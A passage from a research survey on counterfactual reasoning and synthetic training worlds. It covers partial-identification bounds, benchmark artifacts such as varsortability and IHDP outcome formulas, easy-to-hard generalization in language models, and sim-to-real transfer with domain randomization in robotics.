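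Independence is also an assumption, and usually a less plausible one. Danisman and colleagues cite research suggesting that a unit's two outcomes are usually positively correlated. This makes sense if good soil helps a crop with or without irrigation. So a designer who knows the subject may be able to choose a better prior than the default, though no experiment can confirm the choice.

### Assumptions that people can defend

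Monotonicity is the best-known assumption of this kind. For a drug, it means treatment never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened. In the example with recovery rates of 30% and 60%, only the first column of the table satisfies this assumption, so the answer is exactly 43%.

Subject knowledge can support or undermine such an assumption. It's reasonable to think that a seat belt seldom kills someone who would have survived without it, but irrigation can ruin a field that already drains badly. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, for instance if a trial finds that treatment lowers the recovery rate in some group of patients. Finding higher recovery rates in every group doesn't prove monotonicity, since a few patients in each group may still have done worse because of the treatment.

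Weaker assumptions can narrow the range without choosing a single answer. Lally and colleagues assume that seeing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely in the counterfactual case, or any other outcome more likely. For our patient, the chance of recovery with treatment then can't exceed the usual 60%, so the range shrinks from 43–86% to 43–60%. If we also apply counterfactual stability to every patient, only 43% remains, because any patient who recovers without treatment would then also recover with it.

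Lally and colleagues need such assumptions because uncertainty builds up over a sequence of decisions. If a good result required three steps in a row, each with a probability between 43% and 86%, the overall probability could be from 8% to 63%. They report that without added assumptions, the ranges tend to be loose or to run from 0% to 100%.

Listing every causal possibility is practical only for very small systems. With 10 states and 4 possible actions, each background value specifies the next state for all 40 state-action combinations, so there are 10⁴⁰ possible patterns. Lally and colleagues instead derive formulas for the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities. The formulas also account for uncertainty from estimating the system's ordinary probabilities with limited data. They then search for the smallest set of action changes that would have met a target for the expected result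 in every remaining model. They would reject a change to one dose if it met the target only under Gumbel-max.

### Counterfactuals that do not depend on the rule

Some counterfactuals have the same answer under every rule for the background variables. In the CauGym example about traffic congestion and appearance, the question is about cases with low congestion, but their appearance isn't given. Nothing in the graph influences congestion, so these cases would have behaved like any others if congestion had been high. Their probability of high appearance would then have been 0.0511, the figure printed in the prompt.

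The same approach works when there are common causes and somebody has measured them all. Suppose 70% of unirrigated fields have poor soil and 30% have good soil, and that irrigated fields produce a good harvest 40% of the time on poor soil and 80% on good soil. If soil is the only common cause, the chance of a good harvest on the unirrigated fields, had farmers irrigated them, is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

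The calculation never pairs one field's two harvests, so the answer doesn't depend on the correlation between them. Generators with the same probabilities must therefore give the same answer. But the question is counterfactual only in wording, because an experiment on a sample of those fields could also answer it.

A question that includes the outcome can also be identifiable if we know enough about the equation. In the fertilizer worlds that Miller and colleagues used, the assumption about the equation's form makes the question identifiable, as monotonicity does in the drug example.

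### Training a network to give a range

A network can also output the range of answers consistent with the data. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) train a PFN to do this for average outcomes when a common cause may be missing from the data.

Suppose farmers irrigate half of their fields, and 80% of the irrigated fields have a good harvest. We want to know what share of all the fields would have a good harvest if irrigated. If the unirrigated fields could differ from the irrigated ones in any way, the share among the unirrigated fields could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall share is then between 0.5 × 80% = 40% and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. If we assume a limit on how different the fields are, the range gets narrower. Sensitivity analysis calculates the range for different limits, so the user can see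 how strong a missing cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

The user enters the dataset and the limit, Γ, and the network estimates the lower and upper bounds. Javurek and colleagues considered training it to predict the average outcome and deriving the bounds from its uncertainty. They decided against this because data can determine the ends of the range, but the probabilities inside it would come entirely from the prior, as the 0.2 in the drug example does.

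Their approach makes the training data harder to produce. A simulated world has one true average outcome, but the bounds depend on all the other worlds that would produce the same data. So for each case, the generator searches for the distribution of the missing cause that makes the average as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the distribution seen under treatment. It repeats the search with 50 different penalties to cover a range of values of Γ. Starting each search from the previous solution made this 1.9 times faster.

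Javurek and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 synthetic datasets with 1,024 cases each, which gave more than a billion examples for each bound. They used a type of sensitivity analysis with an exact formula, so they could check the results. On new synthetic data, the network's 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5%. These figures don't measure how well the method works on real datasets, and the user can't determine the right value of Γ from any dataset.

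The bounds also apply only to averages among people with the same recorded features. In the trial from worlds A and B, treatment is random and no common cause is missing, so the network should output a recovery rate of 50% with the drug and 50% without it. It would not estimate the probability that the untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug. A generator could calculate bounds on that probability too and use them as training targets, but in this trial they would be 0 and 1.

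## Do results in synthetic worlds predict results on real systems?

Experiments can answer many causal questions, though no trial can show what a drug would have done for one particular patient. Researchers can therefore check whether the methods that do best on synthetic data also do best on real systems where experiments have established the answer. If so, developers could use cheap synthetic tests to choose methods for real work. Most of the evidence concerns algorithms that recover causal graphs or estimate effects from tables of data, and little of it involves language models.

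### Sorting by variance

Researchers often test algorithms for finding causal graphs on worlds made of simple sums. For example, suppose rain R affects soil moisture M, and moisture affects yield Y:

R = N₁

M = R + N₂

Y = M + N₃

The three N terms are independent noise, each with a variance of 1. Moisture has all the variation of rain plus its own noise, and yield has all the variation of moisture plus its own noise, so the variances of rain, moisture and yield are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the columns from least to most variable recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

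Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald call this pattern varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), and measure it as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower variance to a higher one, with ties counting as half. This world has three paths (rain to moisture, moisture to yield, and rain to yield through moisture), and the variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. But this value depends on the units. If we record yield in units ten times as large, its variance drops to 0.03 and varsortability drops to 1/3. If we standardize every column to a variance of 1, every path is a tie and varsortability is 1/2, which is chance level.

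Common generators draw each arrow's strength, ignoring the sign, from between 0.5 and 2, so two-thirds of the arrows amplify the cause's variation. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear worlds that Reisach and colleagues simulated with similar settings.

Some leading algorithms benefited from this pattern, apparently by accident. One of them, NOTEARS, searches for the graph without loops that has the smallest squared error. If rain causes moisture, the error for these two variables is the variance of rain (1) plus the variance in moisture that rain doesn't explain (1), which totals 2. With the arrow reversed, the total is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the correct direction has the smaller error. After standardization, the total is 1.5 in both directions, so the error no longer distinguishes them.

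Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to choose each one's causes from those before it. On the raw synthetic data, it matched the leading methods NOTEARS and GOLEM. After standardization, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM, which had performed excellently, did far worse. A second version of GOLEM, which allows the noise to differ between variables, improved. On the Sachs protein data, varsortability was only 0.57, and the methods did not show the same pattern of results as on the synthetic data.

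Standardizing the finished data removes the differences in variance but leaves another clue to causal direction. In the farming example, the correlation is 0.71 between rain and moisture and 0.82 between moisture and yield, because noise makes up a smaller share of each later variable. Standardizing doesn't change these correlations, so we can guess the direction of a chain by checking which way they rise. Reisach and colleagues showed that this method does better than chance on standardized data. It also works on data generated with an earlier fix, which rescales the strengths of the arrows to keep variables on a similar scale.

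A more thorough fix would be to standardize each variable before using it to compute the next. Both correlations in the example would then be 0.71, and the clue would disappear. Removing the clue matters for training as well as testing, because a network trained on worlds that contain it can reduce its errors by learning the clue, much as language models can answer some of UniCo's questions with a simpler calculation.

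### The formula behind the outcomes

Tests of effect estimators have a similar problem when researchers simulate the outcomes. In the usual version of IHDP, the benchmark based on premature babies, the formulas are roughly

Y(1) = s − a

Y(0) = exp(s + b)

where s is a weighted sum of a baby's features, and a and b are constants. The effect, s − a − exp(s + b), is therefore at least as complicated as either outcome. This favours methods that estimate the two outcomes separately and subtract one from the other.

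In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) investigated why a neural network of this type, TARNet, usually beats causal forests on IHDP. Causal forests combine many decision trees and estimate the effect directly. The researchers added the untreated outcome to the formula for the treated outcome, which left a simple effect of s − a. This reversed almost all the rankings, and the causal forest did best throughout.

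The usual way of reporting results also favoured the neural networks. IHDP has 100 versions with different random weights, and the standard deviation of the effect ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across them. A few extreme versions therefore dominate the average error. In versions where the effect varied little, the forests beat the neural networks.

A second benchmark, ACIC 2016, favoured forests for a different reason. Its designers turned 27 count variables into yes/no variables before using them to compute the outcomes, which suits decision trees because they split variables in two. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the converted variables to TARNet and a forest, TARNet improved substantially but the forest did not improve.

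CausalPFN's strong average rank on IHDP, ACIC and Lalonde therefore depends partly on how well the method suits the formulas. RealCause instead fits a model to real data and uses it to simulate outcomes, but Curth and van der Schaar expect such benchmarks to favour estimators that resemble the fitted model.

### Running the same query twice

*The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling. Of the 91 that evaluated a method, 74 used synthetic data. Only six used real data and also measured how well the method predicted the effects of interventions.

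Gentzel and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three software systems, including the database program Postgres. The units were database queries, the treatments were configuration settings, and the outcomes included running time. They could run the same query under every setting and record each outcome. This comes unusually close to observing a counterfactual, but running times also vary by chance, so a second run doesn't have exactly the same background variables as the first.

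To imitate ordinary records, the researchers kept one run of each query and chose its setting partly according to the query's features, as a database administrator might. Three algorithms then learned causal models from these records and predicted the effects of the settings. The researchers compared the results with tests on synthetic data from models fitted to the same systems. Some rankings of the algorithms agreed, but others differed considerably, especially for Postgres. Rankings also depended on which algorithm had produced the fitted model. Three algorithms and three systems are too few to estimate how often rankings change, but the results show that the algorithm that ranks first on a real system may not rank first on synthetic data, even when that data is modelled on the same system.

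The choice of score matters too. Counting wrong arrows in a graph gives the same penalty for missing the arrow from irrigation to yield as for missing an arrow with almost no effect. When Gentzel and colleagues ran synthetic tests of one algorithm, the number of wrong arrows was only very weakly related to the error in the predicted effects. Garant (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, had also found that these two measures often correspond poorly.

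### Switching genes down

Much larger experiments exist in biology. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used measurements of gene activity in about 163,000 single cells from each of two human cell lines. Experimenters had reduced the activity of 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other, one gene at a time. They left about 11,000 cells in each line unaltered.

Nobody knows the true network of influences among these genes, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the algorithms mainly on held-back experimental results. If an algorithm drew an arrow from gene A to gene B, they measured how much suppressing A shifted B's activity. They also sampled pairs with no predicted path from A to B and counted how often suppressing A changed B anyway.

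Experimental data should make it easier to find the right graph, because graphs that fit observations equally well can predict different experimental results. Algorithms that use experimental data do better on synthetic benchmarks, but on the real cells they did no better than algorithms that use only observations. For example, GIES, which uses experimental data, didn't outperform GES, the version that uses only observations.

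Simple methods did well. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from that of the others, ranked first on one cell line and second on the other. Sortnregress ranked third and first, respectively, so sorting by variance is useful outside simulations too. The scoring may also have helped it, because highly variable genes have more room to shift.

The experiments may have brought so little benefit for several reasons. Most of the algorithms couldn't handle all the genes at once, so the team ran them on smaller groups, which can hide common causes. Genes also influence one another in loops, which many of the algorithms assume don't exist, and the measurements are noisy. It is hard to separate these explanations using real data alone.

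*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) therefore tested methods on simulated and real gene data. The table compares five methods on a clean simulation of 10 genes and on 40 selected genes in real melanoma cells. The simulation score is F0.5, which is like F1 but penalizes false arrows more heavily than missing ones.

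| Method | How it works | Clean simulation | Real cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVICI | A network trained on synthetic causal worlds | 0.92 | Usually second, in a version trained on simulated gene data |
| DCDI | Fits a causal model to observations and experiments | 0.90 | Close to chance |
| Mean Difference | Ranks arrows by the average change after suppressing a gene | 0.80 | Best |
| GIES | Searches for the graph that best explains observations and experiments | 0.76 | Close to chance |
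| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others | 0.53 | Usually third |

Measurement noise helps explain the change in ranking. In a larger simulation with 40 genes, DCDI did best when the measurements were perfect. When Sprengel and Velten added the random counts and missing readings typical of real cell measurements, DCDI and AVICI got much worse, and Mean Difference did best. But noise alone was not enough to predict the result on real cells. In the noisy simulation with 10 genes, GIES did best. It found 92% of the true arrows, and 75% of the arrows it predicted were correct.

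Mean Difference has an advantage in the real test because the main scores depend on how strongly genes respond to an experiment, and the method ranks arrows by almost the same thing. It also did best in a separate comparison with published groups of related genes, so the scoring probably doesn't fully explain its strong results. No method did well there, with scores ranging from 0.13, which is chance level, to 0.27. On the full set of 221 genes, no two methods' networks overlapped by more than 4.8%.

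Generated data can still be useful alongside real experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that predicts the results of gene experiments nobody has run. When the researchers added these predictions to the real measurements, some of the best methods from a contest based on CausalBench missed fewer links.

### A wind tunnel and a light tunnel

The true causal graph is easier to establish in a machine than in a cell. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, that take measurements while a program changes their settings. The wind tunnel has 32 variables, including fan speeds and air pressures, and the light tunnel has 41, including lamp brightness and the angles of two polarizing filters. Gamella and colleagues worked out the causal graphs from physics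 and the design of the devices, then checked them with randomized experiments. The graphs may still omit some weak effects.

The clearest contrast between synthetic and real data comes from a test involving Malus's law, which gives the share of polarized light that passes through a filter as cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the light's polarization and the filter. Gamella and colleagues used an algorithm to find a formula for the readings from a light sensor. On synthetic readings that followed the law with simple added noise, it returned the correct formula every time. On the real readings, its formulas depended strongly on the random starting point, although they all fitted the data about equally well.

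Another algorithm, PCMCI+, finds causal graphs in time series. It did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though the data matched the conditions it was designed for. As its assumptions would suggest, GES found the strong linear effects of the lamp but had trouble with the nonlinear effects of the filters.

Some causal theory carried over well to a real device. When Gamella and colleagues predicted a light reading using only its direct causes, the error changed least as they altered other parts of the device. Adding other variables improved predictions under the original conditions but worsened them after the researchers changed those variables, directly or indirectly.

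The follow-up *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella et al., 2025) tested methods that try to recover underlying causes from raw measurements such as images. These methods assume that the causes combine in certain ways to produce the measurements, and some depend heavily on these assumptions, which did not hold in the real data. ProximalFM's advantage over other effect estimators had disappeared on a causal chamber.

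### When failing a simple test matters

Despite these results, Gentzel and colleagues and Gamella and colleagues still consider simulations useful. Synthetic tests let researchers change one thing at a time while knowing the right answer, which makes it easier to see why a method fails. For example, Curth and van der Schaar changed one formula, and Sprengel and Velten added and removed measurement noise, which nobody can do with real cells.

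The other argument is that failure in a simple world can be informative even when success is not. Gamella and colleagues make this argument about their devices, which are real but much simpler than most systems of interest. Suppose 20 out of 100 methods would work on a real problem. 19 of those 20 pass a synthetic test, but so do 48 of the 80 that would not work. Passing the test raises a method's chance of working only a little, from 20% to 28% (19 of 67), while failing lowers it to 3% (1 of 33).

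The argument holds only if nearly every method that works on the real problem would also pass the test. If only 12 of the 20 good methods passed, a method would have a 20% chance of working whether it passed or failed, so failing would not be evidence against it. For failure to be informative, the simple world should satisfy the method's assumptions and require only skills that the real problem also requires.

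GRNBoost2 had the lowest score on the clean simulation with 10 genes, but it did better than DCDI and GIES on the selected genes in real cells. A developer who kept only the top scorers from the clean simulation would have dropped it. GRNBoost2 often reversed the arrows in the simulation, which matters to anyone planning an experiment, but it handled noise well.

If a language model can't work out the irrigated yield when given the equation and the soil quality, it is unlikely to do so reliably when it has to find both itself, because the real task includes the same calculation. But ReplaySCM didn't let models run code, so a failure there is weaker evidence about a model that can. And a model that fails Lu and colleagues' strict scoring may still give probabilities accurate enough for a farmer deciding whether to irrigate.

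## Does training on easy problems prepare a model for hard ones?

People who train models on synthetic counterfactuals hope the skill will carry over to real ones, whose answers nobody can check. People who train language models on mathematics and science have a similar hope, because they have many correct answers to school exercises but few to research problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the general strategy as training on tasks that are easier to supervise and hoping that the performance generalizes. Researchers have tested this strategy on ordinary problems by training without the hard ones, even though they know the answers.

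### Third-grade science and college physics

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U)

U is the model's accuracy on the hard questions without any training examples, E is its accuracy on those questions after training on easy examples, and H is its accuracy on them after training on hard examples. If these are 50%, 58% and 60%, easy training recovers 8 of the 10 points gained from hard training, or 80%.

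They defined hardness in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and how easily other language models learn to predict the answer. Across four sets of questions, training on easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. In one test, Llama 2 70B was given ten solved examples in its prompt before answering college science and mathematics questions. It recovered 74% of the gap when the examples were eighth-grade science questions and 57% when they were third-grade ones.

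Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already had from its initial training, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. This is encouraging if a model already knows how to do abduction and needs only a little training to start using it, but less so if the model can't do the hard version at all.

Chess is a less encouraging example. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles from a chess website, where a puzzle's difficulty rating rises when people fail to solve it. They trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly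 worse.

In their main experiment, Burns and colleagues study a related problem, in which the training answers are unreliable. A small model labels the questions, and a much larger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model would be more accurate than the small one if it trained on correct answers, and the researchers measure how much of that gap it closes with the small model's labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It closed nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the larger models usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

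Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, because the models had probably read similar questions and human answers during their initial training. This matters a lot for individual counterfactuals. A model may have read a great deal about how irrigation affects crops, and training on easy problems might help it use that knowledge, but it can't have read what one particular field would have yielded with different irrigation.

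Another concern is that the training data may not match the real questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests cases where a small model labels data that differs from the data it was trained on. The larger model that learns from those labels rarely uses its own abilities as fully as it does when the data match. A generator's worlds will usually differ from a real farm in this way too.

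### Checking an answer instead of producing it

Judging a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a separate model to judge solutions to easy mathematics problems, then used it on hard ones. This model, called a process reward model, learned to assess whether each step of a solution was correct. The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

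They then trained 7B models by reinforcement learning on problems of all levels. For the hard problems, the only reward came from the judging model. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after this stage for two sets of worked solutions, both limited to easy problems.

| Source of worked solutions | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2 → 45.4 | 12.2 → 14.9 | 19.8 → 29.4 |
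| MetaMath | 44.1 → 53.8 | 14.9 → 16.0 | 28.8 → 34.0 |

The final score of 34.0% was slightly better than the best earlier result for reinforcement learning on all levels, 33.0%. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. Based on the percentages, the MetaMath model solved about 23 more easy problems and 3 more hard ones on the 500-problem test.

The judging model helped more with choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues trained one on introductory programming problems and had it pick the best of 16 programs written by a 34B model. The share of fully correct answers rose from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7% on harder, interview-level problems, and from 0% to 3% on competition problems.

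A judge trained on synthetic counterfactuals might be useful in the same way. In the catering problem, it could detect that a solution changes the number of trays before working out the hidden fee, even if nobody knows the right total. It still could not determine from the bill how the fee works.

### Retests with finer measures of difficulty

Later studies have found less transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, define difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

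P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly at difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

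The definition of difficulty may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, correlated poorly with how difficult the questions were for the models. The best correlation was 0.56, and some were negative. Questions that people find hard can therefore include many that are easy for a model, which makes transfer to "hard" questions look better than it is.

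The retest doesn't overturn Hase and colleagues' result, though. Kordi and colleagues didn't test a model on the group it had trained on, since the questions were the same, so we can't see how much training on hard questions would have helped on hard questions. That is the standard Hase and colleagues used. On one benchmark, ARC, training on any group changed almost nothing, so there was little improvement to transfer.

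Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Studies of reinforcement learning don't settle the question, but several found that training on easier problems improved performance on harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measures difficulty by the complexity of a task, such as the number of steps in a plan. Training on simpler tasks improved results on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, worked best. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a 3B model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three rotations could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five.

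Other studies found the opposite. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the easier of five difficulty levels did not generalize to the harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels had the best average across all five. GRPO learns nothing from a problem while every attempt fails, so practice on easy problems might help by leading to first successes on hard ones. In a *POPE* (2026) experiment with 256 easy and 256 hard problems, adding the easy problems sped up early progress, but the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts soon levelled off below the share it reached by training on the hard problems alone.

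A mixture of difficulties seems safer than either extreme. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a method in which a student model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's feedback. Students that trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally did worse than those that trained on a mix. This fits CauSim's results, where training on worlds of increasing size beat training on only the smallest or only the largest.

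### More steps or a new idea

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask what makes the hard problems hard. Sometimes they just have more steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve 86% of three-step problems but only 60% of ten-step problems. If practice on three-step problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will solve 97% of three-step problems and 90% of ten-step problems. In this case, training on easy problems helps most on the hard ones, even though the model has learned nothing new about them.

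Training on easy problems doesn't prepare a model for a hard problem that needs an idea the easy ones never required. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 40 programs that generate mathematics problems to separate this case from larger problems that need only a familiar strategy. Each type of problem has its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of sides of a polygon or the size of a matrix. They trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning and found clear gains when the test used the same strategy on a larger problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one, though the gains were small on the most complex of these problems.

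Gains were limited on problems that combined skills the model had learned separately. For instance, a model might train on common factors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model improved little or not at all when the familiar strategy no longer worked and it needed a different one.

Vashishtha and colleagues found a similar contrast in counterfactual reasoning about code. RLVR on short if-else functions helped much more with longer if-else functions than with while-loops. Longer functions need more of the same reasoning, but with a loop the model has to track a repeated calculation, which it never practised.

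### What models learn from generated puzzles

Counterfactual generators are one kind of program that produces puzzles and checks the answers for RLVR. Such programs are usually called environments, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) is one collection of them. Newer projects have tried to produce more environments automatically. *SCALER* (2026), for example, turns programming problems into 2,739 environments and adjusts the difficulty of each one during training.

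The variety of puzzles seems to matter more than their number. *RLVE* (2025) describes models trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested on 50 others. All four models in the study did better when trained on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited puzzles, so even the models trained on only one had enough puzzles to practice on. Combining environments can also provide variety. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. A designer of causal worlds would therefore probably gain more from adding new kinds of mechanism and question than from sampling more worlds of the same kind.

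Some gains extend beyond the puzzles. *ReSyn* (2026) reports relative improvements of 27% on BBEH and 14% on BBH, a similar collection of reasoning tasks. A 27% relative improvement would raise a score of 20% to about 25%. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports improvements on a wide range of mathematical tasks after training on seven puzzle games.

Coding performance improves less consistently. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on a single set of logic puzzles often lowered coding scores, and combining two sets reduced the loss. The paper suggests this is because puzzles require answers in a fixed format that doesn't suit programming.

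But better mathematics after puzzle training doesn't show that the puzzles taught any mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several kinds of reinforcement learning, none of them on puzzles. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised the model's score on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on chat, with a reward model that never saw a correct answer, raised it almost as much, to 79.2%. Mathematics training also added 24.4 points on a coding test, although it included almost no programming. Much of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning helping the model use what it already knew, whatever the subject of the training. To rule out this explanation, studies of puzzle training need the kind of control group that the UniCo study lacked.

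In the same study, models with nearly identical scores on checkable problems ranged from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies. A high score on checkable problems is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer an open-ended question, such as why a harvest failed.

### Harder problems and unknown rules

The hard mathematics, science and chess problems in these experiments all have answer keys, and they follow the same rules as the easier training problems. Some counterfactual problems get harder in the same way. If the farm has four hidden soil properties instead of one, and the prompt still gives the equation for yield, the model has to infer more values and do more arithmetic, but the right steps are still abduction, intervention and prediction.

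For problems like this, the evidence reasonably supports training on easier ones. A model that has learned to infer a hidden fee from a short bill is likely to improve on somewhat longer bills, if the text states how each charge works. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that a trained skill can persist when the mix of problems changes. Models that had learned to build search trees, a way of organizing data, kept their advantage over the original model when the trees were more lopsided than in training. The evidence is weaker for large jumps in difficulty and for new forms of the same problem. In the study of procedures across representations, transfer from one form to another was close to zero or negative. Abduction can be too hard to learn even with direct practice, as with Lu and colleagues' most demanding counterfactuals.

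A real farmer's question may instead leave out the equation. Practice at solving Y = S(1 + I) and longer equations like it doesn't supply the equation for that farm. Two rules fitted the earlier ledger, and a model that assumed the wrong one would be off by 4 even if it calculated perfectly.

Existing easy-to-hard methods handle questions without a determinate answer poorly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting a language model to judge whether statements are true. One method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the methods to a mixture of solved mathematics problems and political opinions. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions,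 but none did this reliably. The methods also did worse when something irrelevant stood out, for example when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

A generator could at least produce training examples of undetermined questions. It can search for two worlds that fit the same record but give different counterfactual answers, then label the question "not determined". Canavan and colleagues used a similar label as a benchmark for the other methods, with prompts that presented political claims as "indeterminate". The generator's label would be correct for the worlds it considers, but on a real farm the model would still have to judge which rules are plausible enough to count.

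It would also be hard to tell whether such training had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests validating an easy training task by getting better at evaluating the hard task it stands in for. That may be possible for a research problem, because somebody might solve it later. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific questions. It is even harder to check what an unirrigated field would have yielded last year, because no later discovery will let anyone observe it.

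## What does training in physical simulators show about real use?

Robots offer a more direct test of training in constructed worlds, because anyone can see whether a robot has dropped a block. Engineers often train robots in physics simulators, where practice is cheap and can't damage the robot, and then run the trained network on a real machine, where it usually does worse. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) use the term "reality gap" for the differences between simulation and reality that cause this drop. Simulators leave out effects such as wear, loose gears and flexible parts, and their images lack the richness and noise of real camera images.

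### Making reality one more variation

One remedy is to build a more accurate simulator. Another, domain randomization, randomly varies the simulator's properties, such as friction, weights, lighting and colours, throughout training. If the variation is wide enough, the real world may be just one more variation for the network.

A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average score

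J(π) = ∫ V(π, λ) P(λ) dλ

where λ is one setting of the simulator's properties, P(λ) is how often training uses that setting, and V(π, λ) is how well the policy does there.

Suppose a gripper must squeeze a block with at least 7/μ newtons to keep it from slipping, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The gripper learns the smallest single force that works in the simulator. If the simulator always sets μ to 1, that force is 7 newtons. A real block with a μ of 0.8 needs 8.75 newtons, so the gripper drops it.

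If the simulator now draws μ evenly from 0.7 to 1.3, a force of 7 newtons holds half of the simulated blocks, 8 newtons holds 71%, and 10 newtons holds them all. Training therefore leads to 10 newtons, which also holds the real block. But if the real μ is 0.5, the block needs 14 newtons and slips, even though the average score in simulation is 100%.

Some properties are easier to randomize because the right answer doesn't depend on them. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes this case. The colour of a table has no effect on where a block is, so a network that sees tables of every colour can learn to ignore colour. But the right grip depends on friction, so a robot must either find a grip that works across the whole range of friction or work out the friction from how the block moves.

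Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple shapes in simulated images with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions, without trying to make the images realistic. Its average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and about 1.5 cm on real ones. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The variation had to include what the real scenes contained. When the researchers left other objects out of the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures.

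### A robot hand that turns a block

OpenAI studied the harder case with a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target position after another. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation. They randomized friction, masses and gravity, and added delays, loose motors and small random pushes to imitate effects the simulator lacked. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations.

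The median was 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Without any randomization, the median on the real hand was zero. But with randomization, learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years in a fixed simulator.

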